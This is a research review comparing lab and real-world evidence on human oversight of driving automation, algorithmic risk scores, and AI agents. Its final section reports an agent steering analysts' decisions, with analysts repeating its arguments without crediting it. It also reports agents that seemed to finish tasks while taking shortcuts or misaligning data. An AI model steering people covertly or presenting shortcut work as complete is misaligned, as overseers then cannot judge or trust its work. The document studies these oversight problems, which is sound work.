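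Even a driver who takes over promptly may not be fully attentive. *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (2023) describes an experiment on public roads in which 30 people each received four requests after five or six minutes of automated driving. Everyone in Pipkorn's experiments with automated driving managed to take over, but her thesis reports that drivers looked at the road ahead less than manual drivers did for up to 15 seconds after a request. Measuring only how long drivers took to switch off the automation would not have shown this.

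### Four weeks with the same car

All these experiments recorded people's first encounter with the automation. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people cars for four weeks and filmed them on their own journeys. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports on ten volunteers who drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

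The trial became known for a number that IIHS has since withdrawn. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported little difference at first, but said that after a month people were over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. IIHS later found mistakes in the video coding and changed the figure to 17. Its correction describes this as a comparison with the beginning of the study, but *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) gives 17.4 as the ratio of the odds with Pilot Assist to the odds in manual driving during the last two weeks. The odds with Pilot Assist were 9.55 times as high in the last two weeks as in the first two.

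Such ratios are large partly because people rarely take both hands off the wheel when they have to steer. With Pilot Assist, the ten drivers had both hands off the wheel 0.5% of the time in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two. The 6.2% comes from about one hour of analysed driving and amounts to less than four minutes, made up of roughly 20 episodes averaging 11 seconds. With so little data, the true ratio to manual driving could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 88.

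Keeping hands on the wheel also made no difference in Victor's experiment, so distraction is probably the more useful measure. *Rinse and repeat* covers the original ten drivers (group A) and two later groups of ten (B) and nine (C). The table shows the share of time drivers spent using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or doing something similar.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
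| Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |

Drivers in groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but later they were more distracted with it. Researchers who stopped after two weeks could have concluded that the automation made people more careful. With so few drivers, the early difference was not statistically significant in either group, and the later one was significant only in group B. But in both groups, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled between the two periods.

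Group C did not follow this pattern. These drivers were distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist from the start, and their hands were off the wheel 1.5% of the time in the first two weeks and 2.0% in the last two. Drivers in group B almost never let go of the wheel. Several differences between the groups might explain this. Volvo had updated the software between groups, and group C's training emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups' training emphasised its limits. Group C also used the system far more in the first two weeks, for about two hours per driver, compared with about 10 minutes in group A and 14 in group B, so its drivers may have gone through the same change within days.

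A one-hour experiment cannot detect a change that takes weeks, however realistic the experiment is. Even with a moving platform, heavy traffic and payment for safe driving, a one-hour simulator session would show only how people behave with a system they have just started using. For groups A and B, that would have been a misleading guide to how they behaved later.

The everyday conditions of those weeks may matter more than the hours of exposure, though. Group A's analysed use of Pilot Assist came to about 16 minutes per person over the whole trial, partly because the researchers left out slow roads and dark footage. That would fit into a laboratory session, and half an hour was enough for some of Victor's drivers to rely on the car completely. In ordinary use, people also have a familiar commute, phone calls, food in the car and no researcher in the back. The drivers still knew about the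 cameras, so people in their own cars may let their attention wander more. Reagan and colleagues note that another study found much more hands-free driving among people using Tesla's Autopilot.

### Learning what the reminders allow

In Victor's experiment, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road for half an hour. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, tracked the effect of reminders over a month. They recorded 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot. If a driver ignored the car's attention reminders for long enough, the car slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot.

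Drivers learned to respond to the reminders faster, and fewer reminders escalated in the second half of the month. They also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, which set off more first reminders. They had apparently learned how long they could ignore the road before getting a reminder, and how little they had to do to stop it. The system locked drivers out 16 times in all, but less often as time went on.

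The evidence that the reminders worked is mixed, because drivers responded faster and had fewer lockouts but also spent more time looking away. Mueller and colleagues argue that strong safeguards can shape safer behaviour, since drivers clearly learn a system's rules. A designer could use that ability by making the rules harder to satisfy without watching the road. But a reminder that works well only until drivers learn its timing might do well in a short experiment, so a laboratory study could fail even to show which of two designs is better.

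### Staged emergencies and recorded ones

Naturalistic studies have the opposite weakness from experiments, because ordinary driving contains few emergencies. The three groups in *Rinse and repeat* provided about 139 hours of usable driving, of which only about 31 were with Pilot Assist. If an assisted driver met a hazard like Victor's stationary object once in 1,000 hours, those 31 hours would have about a 3% chance of including one. At that rate, recording 76 such hazards in ordinary use would take about 76,000 hours, whereas Victor and colleagues produced that many in 38 hours of driving.

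The IIHS trial shows that people watched the road less, but not how many more of them would crash as a result. Reagan and colleagues say it is unclear whether drivers are safer with partial automation or without it. A glance at a phone might be less dangerous when the car keeps its lane and its distance, but drivers might glance so much more often that the benefit disappears. IIHS says investigators have found disengaged drivers to be a major factor in every fatal crash with partial automation that it has seen. But these investigations, like aviation accident reports, leave out uneventful journeys, so they can't settle whether partial automation makes drivers safer.

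Researchers can find rare events by collecting recordings from many more people. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) compiles 16,446 clips of drivers taking over from assisted driving. The clips come from 364 drivers and 99 car models, and each runs from 10 seconds before the system switched off to 10 seconds after. Many come from volunteers who use openpilot, an add-on driver-assistance system. These volunteers are probably keener on automation than most motorists.

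Wang and Zhou excluded clips in which the driver simply wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, leaving 6,206 clips. These are hard to compare with simulator results because most simulator research relies on take-over time, and many real take-overs have no request from which to time the driver. In 65.6% of the take-overs that involved braking or steering, the driver started to act before the system switched off, usually by a fraction of a second. The driver's own action often switches it off.

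Wang and Zhou used the recordings to study what happens after the system switches off. They measured time to collision, which is the distance to the car in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car that is 30 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of three seconds. In 2,031 take-overs, the car was gaining on the one ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. This supports Pipkorn's view that a quick take-over is not necessarily safe.

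This doesn't show that drivers reacted too slowly, because brakes take time to work, the car in front may also be slowing down, and people take over when a situation is getting worse. Wang and Zhou built a model of how people brake after taking over, and found that drivers were more likely to intervene when the assisted car had been closing in faster, relative to its distance from the car in front, than the model predicted for a human driver. For each 0.01 per second increase in this difference (closing speed divided by distance), the odds of a take-over in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20%. This suggests that many drivers notice when the car fails to brake as they would, although the measure only slightly improved predictions of when they would step in.

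Wang and Zhou looked more closely at 749 safety-critical cases, far more emergencies than any of the track experiments included. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching another vehicle in its path, and in 40% of those 323, the time to collision fell below two seconds after the driver took over.

But researchers can't use a dataset of take-overs to measure how often drivers fail to take over. Every clip begins with the system on and ends with it off, so in nearly every case either the driver had done something or the system had switched itself off. A driver who stared at a stationary car and waited for the automation to brake, as 21 of Victor's drivers did, might never appear in the dataset. To calculate a rate of missed hazards, researchers would also need the occasions on which a driver should have intervened and did not. They know about every such occasion on a test track, because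 they place the obstacle themselves, but they can't put obstacles in front of commuters on a motorway.

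## Risk scores used by online participants, judges and child-welfare staff

Courts and child-welfare agencies store an algorithm's risk score for each case alongside the official's decision, including cases in which the official ignored the score. Researchers on driving lack records of this kind. A risk score estimates how likely somebody is to do a particular thing, such as miss a court date. Judging when an official should have overridden a score is harder than judging when a driver should have braked, because the score is only a probability and the official's decision can prevent the predicted event, just as refusing a loan prevents a default.

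### Predicting for a bonus

After an arrest in the United States, a court decides whether to release the defendant until trial. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) gave each of 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk short profiles of 25 real defendants. The participants estimated the chance, in steps of 10%, that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again if released. Some also saw an estimate from an algorithm that Green and Chen had built to resemble those used in American courts. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew whether each had missed court or been arrested again.

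Participants earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $2. For each prediction, the bonus was 8 cents multiplied by

1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. A prediction of 50% earned 6 cents whatever happened, while a prediction of 0% earned either 8 cents or nothing.

| | People without the score | People with the score | Algorithm alone |
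|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of the formula (1 is perfect) | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False alarms (rating a defendant high-risk who broke no terms) | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The risk score helped, but people who had it still did worse than if they had copied it. They may have done no better than someone who guessed 30% for every defendant. In the larger dataset the defendants came from, 29.8% broke the terms of release. If the rate was the same in the experiment, that guess would have averaged about 0.79.

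Green and Chen measured the score's influence as the share of the gap between people's unaided estimates and the score that it moved them. If people without the score estimate 40% and the score is 60%, an influence of 0.5 brings the average to 50%. They found an influence of 0.61, so participants gave the score somewhat more weight than their own judgement. Participants' ratings of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the defendants they saw, and the participants most confident in their own predictions tended to do worst.

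Participants also used the score differently for Black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of a score above people's unaided estimate | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Influence of a score below it | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Predictions above the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Predictions below the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |

Much of this came from counting the same facts twice. Participants predicted a higher risk than the score for defendants with more arrests and convictions, which the algorithm had already taken into account. Black defendants had more of these on average. The effect on the estimates was small. When the score was higher than participants' unaided estimate, it raised their predictions by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants.

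### From an estimate to a decision

A judge has to estimate a risk and then decide what to do about it. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether a risk score affects that decision. Their 2,140 online participants considered either defendants or applicants for government home-improvement loans. A quarter of the participants estimated risks, and the rest decided which defendants to detain or which applicants to refuse. Green and Chen gave the two tasks to different people because asking someone to estimate a risk would draw their attention to it.

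| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants: average estimated risk | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Defendants: detained | 44.5% | 42.1% |
| Loan applicants: average estimated risk | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Loan applicants: refused | 22.1% | 23.1% |

In the loan task, seeing the risk score led participants to think applicants were much safer than they had thought, but they did not refuse fewer loans. Green and Chen conclude that seeing a score made people less willing to accept any given risk. At an estimated risk of 30%, the chance of refusal rose from 8.7% to 18.8%. With defendants, seeing the score made decisions depend more strongly on risk. Participants detained fewer people who seemed low-risk and more who seemed high-risk, and the gap between Black and white detention rates grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points.

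A difference in incentives could also explain the loan result. Only the participants who estimated risks received a bonus for accuracy, of up to $1, so they had more reason to study the score than the participants who made decisions. If the decision-makers paid less attention to the score, refusals would have stayed much the same even if nobody became more cautious. They did not ignore it completely, since applicants whose estimated risk fell most tended to fare better in their decisions than other applicants did.

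Green and Chen acknowledge that lay participants in a laboratory are not experts making real decisions. But they expect similar behaviour from officials, because judges and financial professionals have many of the same biases as lay people, and because earlier online findings resembled what researchers had seen in courts.

### How far judges follow a score

In the early 2000s, courts in Virginia began using risk scores to sentence people convicted of nonviolent felonies. The state wanted judges to divert low-risk offenders from jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges diverted fewer than half of the people the system recommended for diversion.

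Risk scores influenced judges' sentences. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just below the cut-off, who were recommended for diversion, with almost equally risky offenders just above it, who were not. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Across all nonviolent offenders, however, the rate of imprisonment did not change, because harsher treatment of people with high scores offset the leniency towards people with low ones. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again report no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

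Judges in Kentucky set bail in a few minutes by telephone, after a court employee describes the case. They could already hear whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high before June 2011, when a new law recommended release without money bail for everybody at low or moderate risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that this change raised the share of these defendants released without money bail by 15 percentage points, from 31%. That implies judges still rejected the recommendation in more than half of the cases, always to impose harsher terms. They needed only a few words to reject it, such as "flight risk".

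Green and Chen summarise an earlier, less favourable study of the same law, which found that the share of all defendants released without money bail rose only to 35% and then drifted back towards its old level. The two results may be compatible, because Albright left out minor offences for which the law required police to stop making arrests, compared lower-risk defendants with high-risk ones, and followed cases only until June 2013.

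*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Imai and colleagues, avoids such before-and-after comparisons by using a randomised trial to evaluate the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment rates a defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. A local table then converts the two ratings into a colour-coded recommendation, from green for the least restrictive to red for the most, as *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains.

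The online experiments were broadly right about overall adherence, since people in both settings took some account of the score without deferring to it. The experiment with defendants also predicted how decisions would shift. Judges in Virginia, like the participants, became harsher towards people with high scores and more lenient towards people with low ones. The court records can't show whether this happened for the reason Green and Chen give, because nobody recorded the judges' own estimates of risk.

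An influence of 0.61 on a percentage and a 46% rate of agreement with a yes-or-no recommendation measure the amount of adherence on different scales, so neither figure can confirm the other. One short session also could not have revealed the decline over the years.

### Blame, youth and other things missing online

Online participants' bonuses fell by the same amount whether they overestimated a harmless defendant's risk by 40 points or underestimated a dangerous defendant's risk by 40. When a judge makes these mistakes, only the second is visible. If a released defendant commits a crime, people can see which judge released them, but nobody can identify a jailed defendant who would have behaved well.

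Albright turns this into a simple model, in which a judge sets money bail if

*p* × *B* > *q* × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested if released without money bail, and *B* is the blame the judge would face if that happened. The chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail is *q*, and *D* is how much the judge minds that. Suppose *p* is 0.2, *B* is 4, *q* is 0.5 and *D* is 1. The left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.5, so the judge sets money bail. If an official recommendation to release the defendant halves the blame, the left side falls to 0.4 and the judge does not set money bail.

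The model can be tested in Kentucky, where judges already had access to the risk levels, so a recommendation based on those levels gave them no new information about the defendant. If judges cared only about information, the law should not have changed their decisions. Albright estimates that judges used the levels in only about 80% of cases before the law required it. After correcting for this, she finds that the recommendation by itself still increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for defendants near the cut-off. Protection from blame would explain this, but judges might also have complied out of respect for the legislature's wishes.

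Virginia introduced risk scores for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for the riskiest. The system could not recommend more lenient sentences than before, yet sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges politically when they were lenient. Many of the judges they interviewed said that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing somebody who reoffends than for jailing somebody who would not have reoffended. Online participants have no such consequences to fear, so an experiment in which the score affects them only by giving them information would miss this effect.

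Judges also have aims other than prediction. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher risk scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If Virginia's judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of being locked up would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. It rose by 4, so the judges prevented nearly three-quarters of the increase. Green and Chen's participants in 2019 tended to set their predictions higher than the score for younger defendants. Each group was doing its job, since the participants were paid to predict and the judges had to decide what a young offender deserved. But a researcher who used the online result to predict how judges adjust for youth would have got the direction wrong.

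This also suggests that an override isn't necessarily an error. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may agree that the risk is high but choose leniency because of the defendant's age. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier researchers probably overestimated how much algorithms could improve on judges because they treated such decisions as bad predictions.

Judges also have working relationships that online participants lack. A Kentucky judge who rejects the recommendation tells a court employee, and will presumably speak to the same office by telephone again. Judges may also resent the score itself. Green and Chen cite fieldwork in which judges resisted risk scores because they disliked the idea that the software might replace or monitor them, and *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) studies judicial resistance to an instrument for predicting reoffending. An online participant who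 rates 25 profiles for about $3.50 has no professional position to defend, and reweighting the sample to match judges in age and education would not change that.

Judges do not always know much more about the person than online participants do. A sentencing judge may have watched the defendant through a whole case, but a Kentucky bail judge hears a summary over the telephone and decides within minutes, which is fairly similar to reading a profile on a screen.

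### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

None of these studies shows whether officials notice when a score is wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally gave child-welfare staff false scores, which researchers could hardly have done deliberately. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test whether experienced staff followed wrong scores in real work.

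Staff at the county's hotline decide whether a call about possible neglect or abuse needs an investigation. Starting in August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20 for most calls, based on the family's records. If the model rated a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, the system marked the call as a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been. Most of the scores staff had seen were right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high.

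The test compares calls that had the same score on the screen but should have had different ones. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated these calls equally often. Instead, among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. This seems to have been sensible, because social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

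Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated calls with inflated scores about as often as calls with correct scores.

| | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Calls that deserved the mandatory mark, before the tool existed | 58% |
| Calls that deserved the mark, after | 71% |
| Calls that displayed the mark, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Calls that displayed the mark by mistake | 57% |

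Staff and their supervisors rejected 43% of the mistaken marks and followed 57%. They may have investigated some of the latter calls even without the mark, because calls with a mistaken mark were often fairly risky anyway and staff investigated about 45% of all calls.

### What the fault can and cannot prove

A wrong zero matters most for a family with a long record, so the calls with understated scores came disproportionately from families whose files contained many causes for concern. Staff had heard the call and could read the correct information in those files, so they could make a better decision than the score implied without suspecting the score was wrong. The comparison therefore shows that staff used other evidence, but not that they recognised a malfunction. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that staff might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each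 score.

A second problem is that the recalculated scores drew on later versions of the records, and some details, such as who was suspected of harming the child, could change after the call. An investigation might turn up facts that raised the recalculated score. Staff would then seem to have been wise to investigate despite a low score, even though the higher score was partly a result of their investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect such changes to matter less than the false zeros.

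Staff investigated roughly the same share of calls that deserved the mandatory mark, whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues infer that the understated scores did no harm. But the share of such calls investigated had risen from 58% to 71% when the tool arrived. If the tool worked by showing staff high scores, the share should not have risen among calls that displayed low scores. Perhaps the calls with low scores had always sounded more alarming than the rest. Staff might also have begun to read every family's file more carefully once the county had a tool built on those files, or the later records might have distorted the comparison. The study's data don't show which explanation is right.

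Even with these doubts, the hotline results are much better than those from Green and Chen's online participants, who had no way to tell good scores from bad and mostly became less accurate when they departed from them. The most likely reason is that the online participants knew almost nothing that the algorithm did not. Each profile contained only the five facts that the algorithm used, plus race and sex, so nobody could have used it to correct a false zero. An experimenter could test this explanation cheaply by giving half of the participants a recording of the call or the full case file.

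People with independent evidence can still follow wrong advice, as the doctors in the heart-sound experiment often did even though they could hear every heartbeat. The hotline staff had learned to judge calls before any score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who started after the tool was introduced would do as well.

Judges do not always filter out errors either, despite real stakes and long experience. In Maryland, people sometimes miscalculated the sentence that official guidelines recommended. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, a study of these mistakes found that judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but were more likely to follow those that were too lenient for violent crimes.

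### Black and white defendants in court

Evidence from outside the laboratory is most mixed for Green and Chen's finding that people use a score unequally. Even studies of the same Kentucky law disagree. The earlier study found no effect on racial disparities, while a 2019 paper by Albright, summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that the gap widened. It widened partly because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, much as the online participants had gone above the score more often for Black defendants. The rest of the widening occurred because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, so white defendants benefited more from them. An experiment that assigns profiles to participants at random excludes this geographic cause.

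Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in racial disparities in Virginia, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' relative sentences. Disparities grew in the courts where judges responded most to the score. Black defendants there had higher scores and also received harsher sentences than white defendants with the same score. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. In that study, judges who used the scores gave low-risk offenders much less jail time but still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders.

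After the Allegheny hotline introduced the tool, investigations of Black children fell slightly and those of white children rose slightly. Staff were about equally willing to investigate high-risk calls about either group.

The online result therefore gives good reason to worry that people will use a score unequally even when the algorithm ignores race. But it does not reliably predict what will happen in a given office, because the outcome there also depends on which officials use the score most and how unequal their decisions were before they had it.

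Green and Chen describe an experiment in which 340 judges sentenced imaginary defendants. Seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a better-off one. The disparity concerned wealth instead of race, but it suggests that professionals, like online participants, can use risk scores unequally.

Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals in the European Commission's experiment followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one, and that the fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. Green and Chen's online participants also couldn't tell how fairly the algorithm treated Black and white defendants. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote in an early account of the Commission's project that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice", which would fit how often judges departed from their risk scores. In interviews and workshops,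 the professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so they may have brought some of their employers' aims into the experiment.

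## Supervising AI agents in trials and in daily work

An AI agent is a language model with tools for actions such as running code, editing files or sending messages. A person gives it a goal, and the agent plans the steps and carries them out.

A risk score gives an official one number, but an agent may make dozens of choices before it delivers a result. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in a randomised trial.

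### The farm-advice trial

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advice programme. The analysts all practised causal inference, working out from data what causes what. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for the evaluation and then recommended either extending or ending the programme.

Before that, each analyst had to make four decisions about the analysis. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the two defensible options for each decision. For every analyst and every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, and to drop it if the evidence pointed the other way. The analysts did not know about the coin flips. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*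 gives the results for each decision.

| Decision | Options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost, or per hectare | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | By production, or all equally | 90% |
| How to compare farms | By adjusted level of productivity, or by change over time | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | All members, or only those enrolled in the programme | 81% |

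On average, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Equivalently, they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. Suppose the agent's preference determines 72 of every 100 decisions, and analysts would make the other 28 the same way regardless. The coin flip that set the agent's preference would match about half of those 28, so analysts would choose the agent's option in 72 + 14 = 86 cases. The 72-point difference is the better measure of the agent's influence because the 86% includes those 14 chance matches.

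Some analysts had already taken a side before the agent made its case. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, they switched 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. The agent disagreed about half the time, so these analysts must have ended up with its option in roughly 77% of cases, the average of 60% and 94%. The rate for all analysts was 86%, so those who had not taken a side must have followed the agent more often. This does not show that making everybody commit to an answer first would help, because the analysts who took a side may have had stronger opinions. In the heart-sound experiment, doctors who had to answer first resisted bad advice no better than the rest.

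The agent's effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. When the agent favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, meaning an effect at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the agent had no influence. They had also planned to test whether the agent could lead analysts to recommend something that contradicted their own estimate. That effect was 23 points but also not statistically significant.

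Obozrevatel reports that the researchers attributed the smaller effect to the analysts already having their results by this stage and the cooperative having set a threshold of a 3 to 4% gain in productivity. But the agent had already influenced the choices behind those results. If the programme raised yields by 5% per hectare but only 1% per dollar spent, an analyst who had accepted the agent's preferred measure could apply the threshold without further advice and still reach a conclusion that the coin flip had determined. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Fifty people are too few for a precise figure, but the result suggests that an overseer who scrutinises only the final recommendation may miss the agent's influence on earlier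 decisions.

### Reasons that came from the agent

When the researchers asked analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent. In the closing questionnaire, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, although the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the others.

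Most analysts recalled their decisions accurately, unlike the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that had not been there. Repeating an argument does not prove that the analysts were careless, since people naturally repeat good arguments that have persuaded them. People also tend to explain why they used a method without mentioning where they heard the reason. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. A written justification could look the same either way, so employers who ask staff to document their reasons would not learn how much of the thinking was the staff's own.

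Turner suggests giving the agent standing instructions to make each choice explicit and to explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The trial did not test such instructions, but they would be easy to add as another condition.

### From a fictional cooperative to a real client

The trial avoids two common weaknesses of oversight experiments, because the participants were qualified for the task and the agent was a working system. In List's classification, it comes close to an artefactual field experiment. The 50 analysts were willing to use an agent, while another 11 chose to work without one.

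The agent's preferences were less realistic. The researchers deliberately strengthened these preferences to measure their influence. They warned that the influence could be weaker in everyday work, depending on the analyst's own views, how clearly the client has defined the task and how the model behaves. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases* reports that they also acknowledged testing only one task. An agent that presented both options evenly would steer analysts less, so 86% is not a forecast for ordinary use. The direction of the effect is more likely to hold than its size, since large laboratory effects rarely changed sign in Mitchell's comparison.

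Because the client was invented, the analysts had no real stakes and no client to question. A real adviser could phone the cooperative and ask whether its members are shorter of land or of money, and the answer might settle how to measure productivity. The Allegheny hotline staff had similar independent evidence in the calls and files. Without such evidence, the analysts had less reason to prefer either option, which probably made them more willing to accept the agent's choice.

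The trial's participants also had no colleagues, so its results don't show whether a second analyst at work would be more likely to question the choice of measure or to accept it after reading a fluent justification.

Trials and daily work also differ in how long people spend with an agent. The median analyst finished in 65 minutes, whereas Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Someone who works with an agent that much might learn which methods it tends to use and allow for that, or might stop checking, as some drivers did within weeks.

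The biggest limitation for studying oversight is that the choices had no correct answer. An analyst who accepts one of two defensible options has not made a mistake, and may sensibly save their effort for something else. The 86% therefore doesn't measure the rate of commission errors or how many of an agent's actual mistakes these analysts would have caught. Deferring this way may do one client no harm, but if many consultancies used the same model, their reports could all lean the same way, and readers might mistake that for independent agreement.

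The trial includes a little evidence about mistakes. Three of the 50 analysts who used the agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who worked without it. Those 11 took a median of 90 minutes. Mediafax notes that the groups were not comparable, because the analysts who worked without the agent had less experience on average. Still, most of the analysts who followed the agent's preferences produced sound work.

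In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals took a data-science hiring assessment with the same agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more of the work got further through the assessment but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, but finished less. Delegation didn't necessarily cause the invalid solutions, since people who know less may both delegate more and make more mistakes. Thinking aloud to a researcher may also have made participants more careful than they would be alone.

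### Developers and biologists at work

A June 2026 study by Dhanorkar and colleagues provides evidence from real jobs, based on interviews with 17 software developers. The researchers looked for experienced people, and 12 of the 17 used agents every day. They recruited participants through professional contacts and those people's contacts. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the developers, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk.

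The developers oversaw the agent by configuring it before giving it a task, planning the work with it, watching it run, and reviewing what it had produced. A one-session trial can include planning, watching and reviewing, but it gives people little chance to learn how they want the agent configured. A developer who has seen an agent damage a file can restrict its permissions for every later project. In the farm-advice trial, the researchers had configured the agent's preferences, and analysts had about an hour to find anything they might want to change.

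The developers settled for efficient oversight because thorough checking took too long. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports in its summary of the interviews that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, while others assumed that the agent would do what its plan said. Tests check only what somebody thought to test, so a program that calculates delivery dates could pass every test and still fail on public holidays. Such shortcuts are sensible if they rarely fail, but interviews cannot establish whether that is so. However, a trial with an unfamiliar task might not have revealed the shortcuts at all.

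Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, observed a computational biology laboratory for the research institute Data & Society. Biologists and computer scientists there evaluate how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary laboratory work, including running analyses, drawing plots and updating results files. The team runs the agents on repeatable tasks without watching them continuously, then examines their outputs, logs and traces of their steps.

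Passi and Singh describe cases in which an agent seemed to have completed a task, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or misaligned the data. Sometimes the people were at fault because they had worded the instructions in a way that changed what they were testing, or had compared the agent's result with a flawed reference. Someone who checked only the final output could easily miss such problems, because a plot made from misaligned data can look normal.

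Although this is fieldwork, it does not represent everyday supervision, because the team's job is to find out where agents fail and it can rerun the same task under the same conditions. A biologist who needs one plot for tomorrow's meeting has less time and nothing to compare the plot with. The laboratory is therefore better evidence about what careful checking involves than about how much of it people normally do.

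All three publications suggest that supervising an agent takes more than a button for approving its actions. But Samir Passi contributed to each of them, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Approvals and interruptions

Company records can cover far more people than interviews. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code. Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, but they can let it proceed without asking.

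| | Less experienced users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent could act without asking | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (around 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong.

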